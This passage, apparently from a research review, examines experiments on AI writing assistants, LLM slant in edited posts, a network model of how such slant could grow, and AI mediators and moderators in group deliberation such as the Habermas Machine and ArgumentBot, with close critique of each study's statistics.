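An assistant can also change the tone of a message without changing its position. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) paired 1,574 Americans for online chats in October 2022, each with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In half of the chats, GPT-3 helped one partner by intercepting their message on every other turn and offering three rewordings. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that the other person's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit one or keep the original, and took a rewording about two-thirds of the time.

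The assistant mostly benefited the other person in the conversation. Partners of people who received at least one prompt rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling heard and respected. They also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, meaning willingness to respect opponents and let them argue their case. People who had the assistant didn't report a better conversation, but their reciprocity rose by a similar amount. As the researchers had hoped, neither side's views on gun policy changed more than in unassisted chats. The effects were gone when the researchers contacted participants again almost three months later.

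Among partners in chats that reached all four prompts, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. This estimate is less reliable because only 44 percent of participants were in chats that long, and the AI's rewordings could have influenced who was still talking by the fourth prompt. The first prompt didn't have this problem because it came with the first message of more than four words, before the AI could have driven anyone away. Argyle and colleagues assume that the rewordings didn't affect who stayed, and report several checks in support.

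The control pairs wrote without interruption, so part of the benefit may also have come from the pause that the assistant imposed.

### Help that changes who talks to whom

The gun experiment put people in fixed pairs, so it couldn't test whether a friendlier tone changes whom people choose to talk to. Huq and colleagues studied this in their 60 sessions. Participants in each session discussed whichever of seven political topics, such as immigration or Covid restrictions, divided them most. They started in groups of two to four and talked for three minutes. Then they had a minute to stay, join another group or start a new one, and could read the other groups' conversations before deciding. After four rounds and a final chance to move, the researchers recorded who was in each group.

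Huq and colleagues randomly assigned whole sessions to one of three conditions. In the "no assistance" condition, people wrote all their own messages. In the "individual assistance" condition, GPT-4o suggested messages that expressed the user's own stance, and was instructed to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". In the "relational assistance" condition, GPT-4o also received the other members' stances and had to acknowledge their points or look for common ground.

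| | No help | Help with one's own stance | Help that takes in others' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| People | 187 | 182 | 188 |
| Messages that came from GPT-4o | – | 45.1% | 37.0% |
| People changing group after a round | 31.5% | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| Change per round in stance assortativity, compared with no help | – | −0.010 (*p* = 0.608) | −0.056 (*p* = 0.004) |
| Change per round in the distance between groups' average stances, compared with no help | – | +0.184 (*p* = 0.004) | −0.060 (*p* = 0.350) |

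Groups became more mixed under relational assistance, with assortativity (on a scale from −1 to 1) falling by an average of 0.135 over the session. Without help it stayed level or rose slightly. People moved about equally often in all three conditions, so relational assistance changed where they went. The drop doesn't seem to be a mechanical effect of groups merging, because people gained the most conversation partners under individual assistance, where assortativity didn't fall significantly compared with no help.

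Supporters and opponents of stricter immigration rules ended up in the same chat more often, but they rarely changed their stance, and their opinions stayed almost the same. Because sessions lasted only about half an hour, the experiment can't show whether chatting with opponents for weeks or months would have changed participants' minds.

The *p*-value of 0.004 is for the comparison between relational assistance and no assistant. Individual assistance is the better control because people in that group also had an assistant, and only its instructions differed. The published coefficients imply a *p*-value of about 0.02 for relational versus individual assistance, which is still reasonable evidence. But the regression uses 300 observations, five from each session, and if it treats them as independent, all of these *p*-values are too small. A simpler check would be to calculate the total change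 in each session and compare the 20 relational sessions with the 20 individual ones.

The evidence that individual assistance divides people is less consistent. With individual assistance, the average stances of different groups moved further apart, but assortativity did not differ from the control. Huq and colleagues' summary that individual assistance produces more clustering by opinion therefore depends on the measure used.

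Of the suggestions they chose to use, participants sent 96.3 percent unchanged. They could ignore any they disliked. The set-up also favoured quick acceptance, because sending a suggestion took one click, a round lasted three minutes, and $1.50 of the $6.50 payment depended on active participation. People with individual assistance sent up to 38 percent more messages than unaided people but wrote 24 percent fewer of their own. Those who relied most on GPT-4o also sent the most messages, so its wording made up much of what others read when they decided where to go.

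### Why the mediation analysis is weaker

Huq and colleagues also fit a structural equation model (several linked regressions estimated together) to the 60 sessions to study how relational assistance mixes the groups. In this model, relational assistance makes messages more positive, and sessions with many positive messages become less sorted by opinion in the next round. Once the model includes the number and tone of messages, assistance has no significant effect on sorting by opinion (*p* = 0.683). They conclude that the conversation fully accounts for the effect.

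The experiment randomly assigned assistants to sessions, but it did not randomize how positive or talkative each session became. A few easygoing people can make a conversation cheerful and also be happy to sit with opponents, so tone and mixing can rise together without one causing the other. Relational assistance also made messages both more polite and more respectful, and an automated score for positive words doesn't measure the two separately. Finally, a non-significant remaining effect in 60 sessions doesn't show that the effect is zero.

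Randomising the tone of the assistant's messages would give better evidence. One assistant could write cheerful messages that never mention anyone else's view, and another could acknowledge opposing views in neutral language. If only the second mixed the groups, that would show that the effect comes from acknowledging opposing views rather than from cheerfulness.

### Slant in ordinary edits

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested what LLMs do when told to keep the writer's meaning. Nine LLMs from five families polished posts from Twitter, or turned short arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics. By contrast, Huq and colleagues told GPT-4o how to treat people's stances, and Jakesch and colleagues chose which opinion GPT-3 would express.

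To score a text, the researchers converted its meaning into numbers, as Chen and colleagues did in the description game. They compared these numbers with the average for texts that people had labelled as in favour of the topic and the average for texts labelled as against it. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with texts closer to the "in favour" average scoring nearer to 1. The researchers combined the votes of five such classifiers, giving more weight to the more accurate ones, and this method classified about 87 percent of the Twitter posts correctly. The slant of an edit is the text's score after editing minus its score before.

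When Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, edited Twitter posts, it shifted them towards "in favour" on abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. Other models mostly showed the same pattern. A model's stated opinion predicted the slant of its edits only moderately (*r* = 0.41), and on atheism the stated opinion and the slant were opposed. Asking a model for its views is therefore a poor way to predict how it edits.

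These averages leave out edits that crossed the midpoint, on the grounds that a user would be unlikely to post the opposite of what they meant. Such reversals were common. After Gemma's edits, the classifiers scored 61 percent of anti-feminist posts as favourable to feminism, while under 1 percent went the other way. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the one proprietary model tested, the figures were 19 and 1 percent. Sarcasm seems to be one cause. When a climate sceptic mocked the alarm over cracking ice, another model's edit presented the alarm as sincere and added a hashtag calling for climate action.

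However, the score measures a classifier's confidence, not the strength of the writer's opinion. A wry post by a feminist scored 0.70, and a polished version that declared pride in standing up for equality scored 0.97. The writer may be equally committed in both, and the second may just be easier to classify. If one side of a debate uses more irony, rewriting posts in plainer language could look like a slant towards or against that side.

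Ratings by human readers avoid this problem. In their main study, Röttger and colleagues had 10,017 people rate paragraphs by 1,501 British writers, without mentioning AI to them. Each writer had composed a paragraph alone and approved an AI version. The AI versions made the writers seem more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident, by 7.8 points. The changes were smaller, but still present, when the AI had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

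Writers said they did not want the AI to make them seem more extreme, but telling it to preserve their stance didn't significantly reduce this effect. Generating several versions and choosing the one predicted to distort the stance least cut the effect from 7.4 to 3.4 points. However, the share of writers who preferred the AI text fell from 59 to 49 percent. Versions that made writers look less extreme also made them look less confident and less clear, which they disliked.

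The edits also affected readers' own opinions. In a further experiment with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further towards the writer's side than unassisted ones did. The difference was 2.9 points when the AI had changed the impression of the writer most, and it disappeared when the AI had changed that impression little. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion makes the text more persuasive. But the AI changed weak paragraphs most, so the unassisted paragraphs in the 2.9-point comparison may have been unusually unpersuasive.

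### An audit of X's "Explain this post"

A platform can also influence how people read messages that nobody has edited. On X, users can press a button to have Grok explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the button's public instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They asked Grok for three explanatory claims about each post, did this five times, and had GPT-5.4 classify the resulting 1,170 claims.

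For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of the claims supported the post's side and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported that side and 4 percent opposed it. The estimated gap in support between the two groups of posts was 24 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 9 to 38.

The researchers then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. One of them asks for insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it widened the gap in support by about 20 points, and without it no significant gap remained. This is stronger evidence than the gap itself because the comparison of instructions used the same posts throughout, while pro-life and pro-choice posts may differ in many ways, such as how often they make factual claims. The audit had no human readers, so it didn't test whether the explanations change anyone's mind. The posts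 were from 2016 and covered a single issue.

### How a small slant could grow

In a network, readers of a slanted message write messages of their own, which the AI may slant again. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this with the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Like the model behind Matakos and colleagues' polarization index, it combines a person's own fixed opinion with the opinions that their contacts express. Opinions lie between 0 and 1, and everyone updates theirs in each round:

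new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion expressed by contacts

The weight λ is called stubbornness. At λ = 1 nobody listens, and at λ = 0 nobody holds on to their starting view.

Tsirtsis and colleagues insert an AI between people. If someone's opinion is *x*, their contacts see

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν

where *m* is the share of the original opinion that survives the edit and ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that it leaves unchanged. The AI acts like an extra contact of everybody's whose opinion is always ν.

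The effect on the average opinion is easy to derive if everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence in total as they receive. Without AI, the average then stays at its starting value, *a*. With AI, let *s* be the amount by which the average has shifted once it settles. The one-off bias, meaning the average change from editing everyone's starting opinion once, is

*B* = (1 − *m*)(ν − *a*)

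When the average is *a* + *s*, the average opinion that people see is *a* + *ms* + *B*. They give this a weight of 1 − λ and their starting opinions the rest, so

*s* = (1 − λ)(*ms* + *B*)

and therefore

*s* = (1 − λ)*B* / [1 − *m*(1 − λ)]

Suppose stubbornness is 0.2, *m* is 0.8, the AI's neutral point is 0.7 and the average opinion starts at 0.5. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The lasting shift is 0.8 × 0.04 / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.089, so the average settles near 0.589. The shift is 0.032 after one round, 0.052 after two and 0.066 after three. The feedback works the same way as in the earlier toy group, where everyone moved by half of the others' average shift.

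Other values give quite different results:

| Stubbornness λ | Share surviving the edit, *m* | One-off bias | Lasting shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.158 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.089 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.033 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.133 | 1.3 |

The network enlarges the bias only if *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which is impossible once stubbornness (λ) reaches 0.5. In the last two rows, light edits have the higher ratio but the smaller total effect, so a large ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large shift.

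### The simulations

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on part of Twitter's network, with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million links, using curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits. They did this because real edits aren't linear and real networks are less even than the simple model assumes. In runs where 40 percent of users initially leaned in favour of abortion and average stubbornness was 0.3, the average opinion became more favourable as the share of AI users grew. When 60 percent of users used AI, the lasting shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias across different levels of stubbornness and starting opinion. In the linear model, a ratio that high would require stubbornness of about 0.1 or less.

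In the simulations, the average opinion settled, but some individual opinions never did. When the researchers had people with strong opinions use the AI less, the average moved further in the direction of the AI's bias, despite the reduced use. The simple formula is therefore useful for understanding the mechanism but poor for forecasting.

### Which assumptions matter most

Most of the amplification comes from low stubbornness. At a stubbornness of λ = 0.2, someone whose contacts all seem to move by 10 points moves by 8. The experiments above found much smaller shifts. Röttger and colleagues' readers moved 1.4 points further after an AI-assisted paragraph, and few of Huq and colleagues' participants changed their stance. These were brief encounters between strangers, and friends who talk for years may influence each other more. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite earlier experiments and field data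 that support the averaging rule, but nobody has estimated stubbornness among people who use AI to write to each other.

In the model, the shift also fades once the AI stops editing messages. At λ = 0.2, the average opinion loses a fifth of the remaining shift each round. This happens because starting opinions are fixed in the model. If people instead come to regard their new opinion as their own, the shift could outlast the tool. LinkedIn offered a button for improving posts for more than two years and then withdrew it, which in the model would undo the button's effect.

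Everyone's edits must also push in the same direction. This is plausible for one-click polishing, because different model families have similar slants. It is less plausible for an assistant that follows each user's stance, as under individual assistance, because it pushes supporters and opponents in different directions. Röttger and colleagues' results also make it less plausible, since their AI made writers seem more extreme, whereas the straight-line formula moves everyone towards a single point. In an evenly divided population, edits that exaggerate both sides equally would leave the average unchanged and increase polarization.

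The evidence better supports the assumption that writers accept the edits, because they seldom changed the AI's wording. The model may understate the effect in one respect, because it includes an edit's influence on readers but not on the writer, and Jakesch and colleagues found that writers' own views shift too.

### An experiment that could test it

A test needs people who write to each other repeatedly while an AI edits their messages with a known slant. For example, 20 people could form a network and discuss a local question on which opinions are evenly split, such as a new bus line. In each of eight rounds, they would privately rate the proposal, write a short post, and read the posts of four others. Researchers would randomly assign each network an AI that polishes posts with a slight slant in favour of the proposal, an equal slant against it, or no slant that they can measure. Readers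 would also estimate each writer's opinion. Comparing these estimates for edited and unedited versions of the same post would measure how much a single edit shifts the opinion readers perceive, without relying on a classifier.

Some networks should also run without feedback. Their members would read the same edited first-round posts in every round, so no one would see how others' opinions had changed. With the values from the worked example, the model predicts a shift of 0.032 in these networks and about 0.086 after eight rounds in networks with feedback. If both kinds of network shift by the same amount, feedback does not amplify the shift. The AI could then stop editing for another eight rounds while people keep rating the proposal, to show whether opinions drift back.

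Using opposite slants greatly reduces the number of participants the experiment needs. If changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.15 and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the average changes of 20-person networks would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. To distinguish a lasting shift of 0.089 from the one-off 0.04 by comparing one slant with none, researchers would need about 36 networks per condition, or 1,440 people. Comparing a slant in favour with a slant against doubles the gap, so about ten networks per condition, or 400 people, would be enough. The networks without feedback and those with the unslanted AI would be in addition to these 400 people.

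## AI as mediator, moderator or preparation for group deliberation

An AI mediator or moderator acts on a whole discussion, unlike a writing assistant, which changes one person's message at a time. A chatbot can also prepare each member before the group meets. Researchers testing these uses mostly report success, but they measure it differently. Some want groups to agree more, while others want them to consider more arguments, give better reasons or accept decisions that some members dislike.

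### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher whose account of ideal discussion also underlies the Discourse Quality Index. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a paper in the journal *Science*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The machine imitates a mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes something that everyone might accept. A group usually has five members, and one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes:

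1. Each member privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. An LLM reads all the opinions and writes many candidate group statements.
3. A second LLM predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The software holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats this to produce several statements.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, which decides the actual winner.
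6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The software uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the members rank those too. They then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The elections use a rule that prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Suppose three members want a new bus line and two don't, and the software offers three similar statements in favour and one against. In an ordinary vote, each supporter might pick a different statement, and the statement against would win with two votes to one for each of the others.

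### The comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised a bonus for each one the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and also endorsed it more strongly. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but the difference in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

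A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, and their groups could not critique a draft. The result shows that the AI drafts a statement somewhat better than a motivated amateur, and much faster. A comparison with professional mediators would have to let them question members and revise their proposals.

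The critiques seem to help. Members preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68 percent of cases, but people might favour a later version because they have put more work into it. Tessler and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 245 people wrote critiques and then ranked new statements. The machine wrote some of these statements with access to the critiques and others without it. People preferred those that took the critiques into account, so effort alone can't explain the preference.

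### Whether the machine reduces division

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 percentage points, a four-to-one split scores 60, and unanimity scores 100. Across three sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, the score rose by about eight points on average. One person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In one set, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent.

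To test whether merely reading others' opinions could explain this change, Tessler and colleagues had another 372 people, as a control, rate each other's written opinions without seeing a group statement. Their groups did not become less divided (a change of −0.5 points, *p* = 0.64), and the difference from the mediated groups was significant. However, the researchers recruited the control participants separately, so differences between the two sets of participants could have contributed to the result.

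In the human-mediator experiment, opinions converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the group preferred the human's statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the convergence may come from private mediation itself, whether a human or an AI drafts the statement. This analysis is only exploratory, because groups that liked their mediator's statement may have been easier to reconcile.

### Majorities and minorities

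A machine that seeks wide endorsement could simply write what the majority thinks. To check this, Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into numbers and placed them on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority:

statement = *w* × minority average + (1 − *w*) × majority average

The minority made up 29 percent of the group on average, and its weight *w* was also 0.29 in the first statement but rose to 0.36 in revised statements. If the majority's texts average 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the minority's average 0.2, the revision moves the statement from about 0.63 to 0.58. The revised statement gives the minority more than its proportional weight but is still closer to the majority's texts.

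A text's position on this line doesn't show whether it includes the minority's reasons. It is also a rough measure, since it explained only 41 percent of the variation in members' own ratings of their stance. Although the statements moved towards the minority, people tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) criticises the machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, for letting even a slight majority override a minority. Suppose three residents slightly prefer a statement supporting a daily bus to one supporting a weekday trial, while the other two accept the trial but can't accept the daily bus. The daily bus wins three to two, because rankings don't record how strongly people feel. Such cases are less likely when the candidate statements are good,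 and the average weight of 0.36 suggests they aren't the norm. But an average doesn't protect the minority in any particular group, so the paper calls for a rule that guarantees minorities some influence in every case.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing website. For a more representative test, the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions with the machine. Endorsement was similarly high, and division fell again.

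Opinions also moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. The evidence was weaker for shifts towards encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Views on Brexit didn't change.

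These shifts could mean that people in different groups found the same arguments convincing, or that the AI pushed them all the same way. Tessler and colleagues found that groups whose statements leaned more towards "agree" did not shift significantly more in that direction (*p* = 0.15). That makes a strong push less likely, but if the AI tilted every group's statements equally, comparing groups wouldn't reveal it. The assembly had no control group, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the questions and answering them twice. It also didn't include expert testimony, a standard part of citizens' assemblies.

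### Fishkin's objection

James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the deliberative poll, objects that the participants hardly talk to each other. They write to the machine, read its output and write to it again, without asking each other questions or having to answer any.

Tessler and colleagues see advantages in having members write to a machine rather than talk to each other, because everyone gets the same space, nobody can dominate, and members feel less pressure to say what the others want to hear. They concede that members miss nonverbal cues and the chance to get to know each other, and they recommend using the machine as part of a larger process. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* argues for AI mediation using Fishkin's own "trilemma", which holds that mass participation, political equality and deliberation are hard to achieve at the same time. An AI mediator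 might ease this conflict by making deliberation cheap enough for many people to take part, but only if writing to a machine counts as deliberation, which Fishkin disputes.

The control condition doesn't resolve this disagreement, because those participants didn't talk either. It shows that reading a group statement reduces division more than reading separate opinions, but it doesn't compare the machine with a conversation. Researchers could make that comparison by randomly assigning groups to half an hour of chat, half an hour with the machine, or 15 minutes of each. They should also ask members afterwards what they think of each other. The answers would help show whether the machine strengthens the human and relational side of democratic participation, as Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues AI should.

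Other critics question the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critiques and concludes that endorsement alone does not show that a deliberation was good, because people must also be able to trace how the system used their contributions, and to contest and change the result. In response to the general worry about consensus, Tessler and colleagues argue that a group statement can set out a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. Under their measure of division, however, only movement towards one side counts as progress.

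The virtual assembly reproduced the main results with new people, but the same team ran it. Other teams have adapted the idea. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders answered questions anonymously and evaluated each other's answers. Software identified answers likely to win support across the groups, models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series turned them into joint statements, and the participants voted on the statements. Because this was a practical application with different software, it can't confirm the size of the effects in the British experiments.

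### AI moderators in live discussions

In other experiments, group members talk to each other and the AI joins their chat. It is hard to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having any facilitator, so *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) compares an LLM facilitator with a human one who received the same instructions. Although the LLM was scripted to intervene six times in each of 70 groups, only 48 groups got all six interventions, mostly because the software skipped a turn when nobody had spoken since its last message.

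*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) had groups choose the best candidate in a task with a correct answer. It compared an LLM that facilitated the whole group, an LLM that helped members individually, and no LLM, with 46 groups in each condition. Group-level help was best at bringing out the relevant facts. In half of the groups that received it, at least two members ended up with access to all of the best candidate's outstanding qualities. But the two kinds of help did not differ significantly in any of five types of message that members wrote.

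Political questions rarely have a correct answer, so a moderator might instead try to get the group to consider all the main arguments. Valeria Vuk, Cristina Sarasua and Fabrizio Gilardi built ArgumentBot to do this and tested it in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*. They first asked 66 experts across Europe about AI in healthcare and compiled a list of arguments from their answers. Groups of four or five then discussed the topic for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, an LLM compared the chat with the list and randomly picked an argument that nobody had mentioned. The bot posted it with a short explanation, beginning with "Have you considered".

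The researchers assigned groups to conditions only after the groups had formed, so the bot couldn't affect who joined. In some groups the bot appeared as an ordinary participant called Alex, and in others as "Alex (Moderator)". The larger second study, with 2,611 people, added versions that identified Alex as an AI.

| Bot's label | Different arguments per group, study 1 | Different arguments per group, study 2 |
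|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | – | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | – | 16.6 |

The main outcome was the number of different arguments each person mentioned. The moderator version raised it by 0.33 standard deviations in study 1 and 0.23 in study 2. The ordinary-participant version raised it by 0.16 in study 1, but this effect did not replicate (−0.01 in study 2). The moderator version may have worked better because members take a suggestion more seriously from someone with an official role, but its messages also had an orange background that made them easier to notice.

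The published *p*-values appear to have been calculated as if members of the same group were independent, because they imply standard errors about as large as the same number of unconnected people would give. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the moderator's effect in study 2 would remain clearly significant (*p* of about 0.004), but the AI moderator's effect would become borderline, with *p* rising from 0.013 to about 0.06.

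The bot also supplied up to three arguments, and groups with it mentioned only 0.8 to 2 more arguments than groups without it. So members may have only responded to some of its suggestions and not thought of more arguments themselves. That still broadens the discussion, but it makes the choice of arguments on the list very important.

Vuk and colleagues also expected participation to become more balanced but found no effect. However, they measured balance by dividing each person's number of comments by the group's average, and the mean of this ratio is 1 in every group. For example, it is 1 whether four people write five comments each or one writes 17 and the others write one each. A regression that compares average ratios would find almost no difference even if the bot had greatly changed the balance of participation. The spread of the ratios within each group would be a better measure.

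Members' own impressions were less favourable. In study 2, people in all four bot conditions felt that opportunities to contribute were less balanced, an effect not found in study 1. In three of the four conditions, they also rated the discussion as less representative of different views, by 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations. By repeatedly raising missing arguments, the bot may have reminded people how much their group had left out. If so, the lower ratings could reflect a more accurate view of the discussion, but the bot may also simply have annoyed people.

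### Telling people that a member is an AI

Study 2 used labels to test whether the bot works less well when people know it is an AI. The AI label lowered the moderator's effect by 0.08 standard deviations and raised the participant's by the same amount, but neither difference was significant. Given the size of the study, the true change for the moderator could be anywhere from a drop of about 0.20 to a rise of about 0.04. The moderator's whole effect was 0.23, so the experiment can't rule out that disclosure removes most of it.

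To interpret the comparison, we also need to know what people thought "Alex" was when it had no label. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work in text chats in teams of three, some of which included one or two unannounced LLM agents. Afterwards, participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI. They labelled 32 percent of the AI agents as AI, but also 28 percent of the humans, so they did no better than chance. People with higher AI literacy did not do measurably better.

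Software could tell agents and humans apart very accurately from the chats, but people relied on signs such as fast replies and fluent or repetitive phrasing, which had little to do with who was human. They trusted agents slightly less than humans on average (5.2 versus 5.5 on a seven-point scale), but an agent's manner made a bigger difference, with supportive agents scoring 5.6 and contrarian ones 4.9.

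ArgumentBot was probably easier to recognise because it posted on a fixed schedule and always began in the same way. If many people had already guessed that Alex was a bot, they learned little from the label. An AI that blends in better might lose more of its influence when people learn what it is. Future experiments should therefore ask participants whether they thought each member was a person or an AI. Yan and colleagues' results weaken the argument that platforms can rely on users to spot AI participants. Without a label, people could mistake an AI moderator that favours one side for another resident.

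### Seven minutes of reflection before the discussion

An AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. Li and colleagues tested this with 391 groups of three people, which discussed work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition or federal funding for public broadcasters. Before the discussion, each person spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, reflecting in writing or watching an unrelated video.

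The chatbot and the writing exercise covered the same three points: the person's main reason, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how an opponent might argue. The researchers instructed the chatbot not to persuade, praise or criticise, and to reply in two or three sentences. But it could introduce a competing consideration when that seemed helpful, so some people may have brought an argument from the chatbot into the discussion.

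On the Discourse Quality Index, groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video (*p* = 0.026 after correction for multiple tests). They scored 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing (*p* = 0.039). Writing hardly improved on the video (0.05). The chatbot's advantage over writing is less secure, because it narrowly misses significance when members, rather than messages, are weighted equally (*p* = 0.054).

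The same model, Gemma, guided the reflection and scored the discussion, so it might have given higher scores to people who had picked up its way of arguing. Li and colleagues checked its scores against those of a second Google model and against human ratings of 108 messages. Both checks support the scores in general, but neither rules out a bias large enough to explain the effect.

Li and colleagues report that the benefit was concentrated in groups that disagreed at the start. The gain over the video was 0.38 standard deviations in those groups and 0.04 in groups without opposing views. But only 88 groups lacked opposing views, and judging by the published intervals, the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* of about 0.2).

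The chatbot seems to have affected when people changed their opinions more than how much they changed them. During the preparation, 30 percent of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 percent of those who wrote and 17 percent of those who watched the video. During the discussion, the video watchers changed their ratings more. By the end, the average change was almost the same in all three conditions (0.73 to 0.79 points), and its direction didn't differ either. This makes it unlikely that the chatbot pushed people strongly to one side.

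People who wrote alone felt they understood the policy less well, which may be a useful correction if they had been overconfident. But their positions also became slightly more extreme than those of people who watched the video (*d* = 0.14), and they reported less empathy with opponents than chatbot users did (*d* = 0.15). After the discussion, the three conditions were similar on most of these measures, perhaps because talking to real opponents gave everyone some of the same benefits as the chatbot.

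### Chatbots that take a side

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a person. The chatbot was based on GPT-3.5, an old model by now, and either always opposed the student, always agreed with them or gave arguments for both sides.

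After the conversation, 59 percent of those whose chatbot opposed their view changed their stated position, compared with 33 percent of those whose chatbot agreed with them and 31 percent of those who heard both sides. Only the difference between opposition and both sides was significant. The paper's summary table also lists the difference between opposition and agreement as significant, but the text does not, and the counts give a *p*-value of about 0.056. A change to "not sure" counted as a change of position, so the opposing chatbot may have made people doubt their view without persuading them of the opposite one.

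In the conversation that followed, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot expressed agreement in 49 percent of their replies, compared with 39 percent after the balanced chatbot and 31 percent after the opposing one. People may have copied the manner of the chatbot they had talked to. An opposing chatbot could make people more willing to reconsider their views but less agreeable when they talk with others.

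But the human partner was a research assistant who followed a script, disagreed with everyone and then worked towards a consensus. This kept the conversations comparable, but the experiment can't show what happens when two people who have both prepared with chatbots meet. The percentages also come from 502 exchanges by only 83 people, and exchanges by the same person are not independent.

*Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two AIs in group chats. The "supportive" AI summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. The "deliberative" AI took a viewpoint missing from the discussion from a Dutch survey of over 12,000 people and argued for it with evidence. Groups discussed compulsory home insulation and similar energy improvements with one AI, and offshore wind power with the other.

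Two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned when they used the supportive AI, while most became more moderate with the deliberative AI. This suggests a risk for any mediator that seeks common ground, because the common ground in a like-minded group may be a view its members already hold too confidently. However, the experiment had only 16 students, and no group went without AI. Chance alone would move all four groups in the same direction one time in eight. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not conclusive.

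### When people lose the vote

Most groups have to decide before everyone agrees. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept the result as legitimate "losers' consent." *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can strengthen this consent by letting the losing side hear from other participants.

Some people talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. An LLM used the interviews to predict how much each person would support a proposal, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. In the second part of the study, 181 people voted on three proposals, and the researchers always told them that the decision had gone against their vote. About half also saw a chart of the interviewees' predicted positions and could click on individual interviewees to read about their experiences and hear recordings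 of their voices. The others saw only the decision.

| Outcome | Effect of the chart on people without an interview, in standard deviations | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the group decided | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the result | 0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Actual support for the policies | 0.10 | 0.32 |

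People trusted the result more, although they didn't come to like the policies. These figures apply only to people who had not given an interview. For those who had, the estimated gain in trust was just 0.18, which is 0.53 smaller. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and reacted more strongly to losing. A town that interviews residents before a vote should therefore expect the smaller gain in trust.

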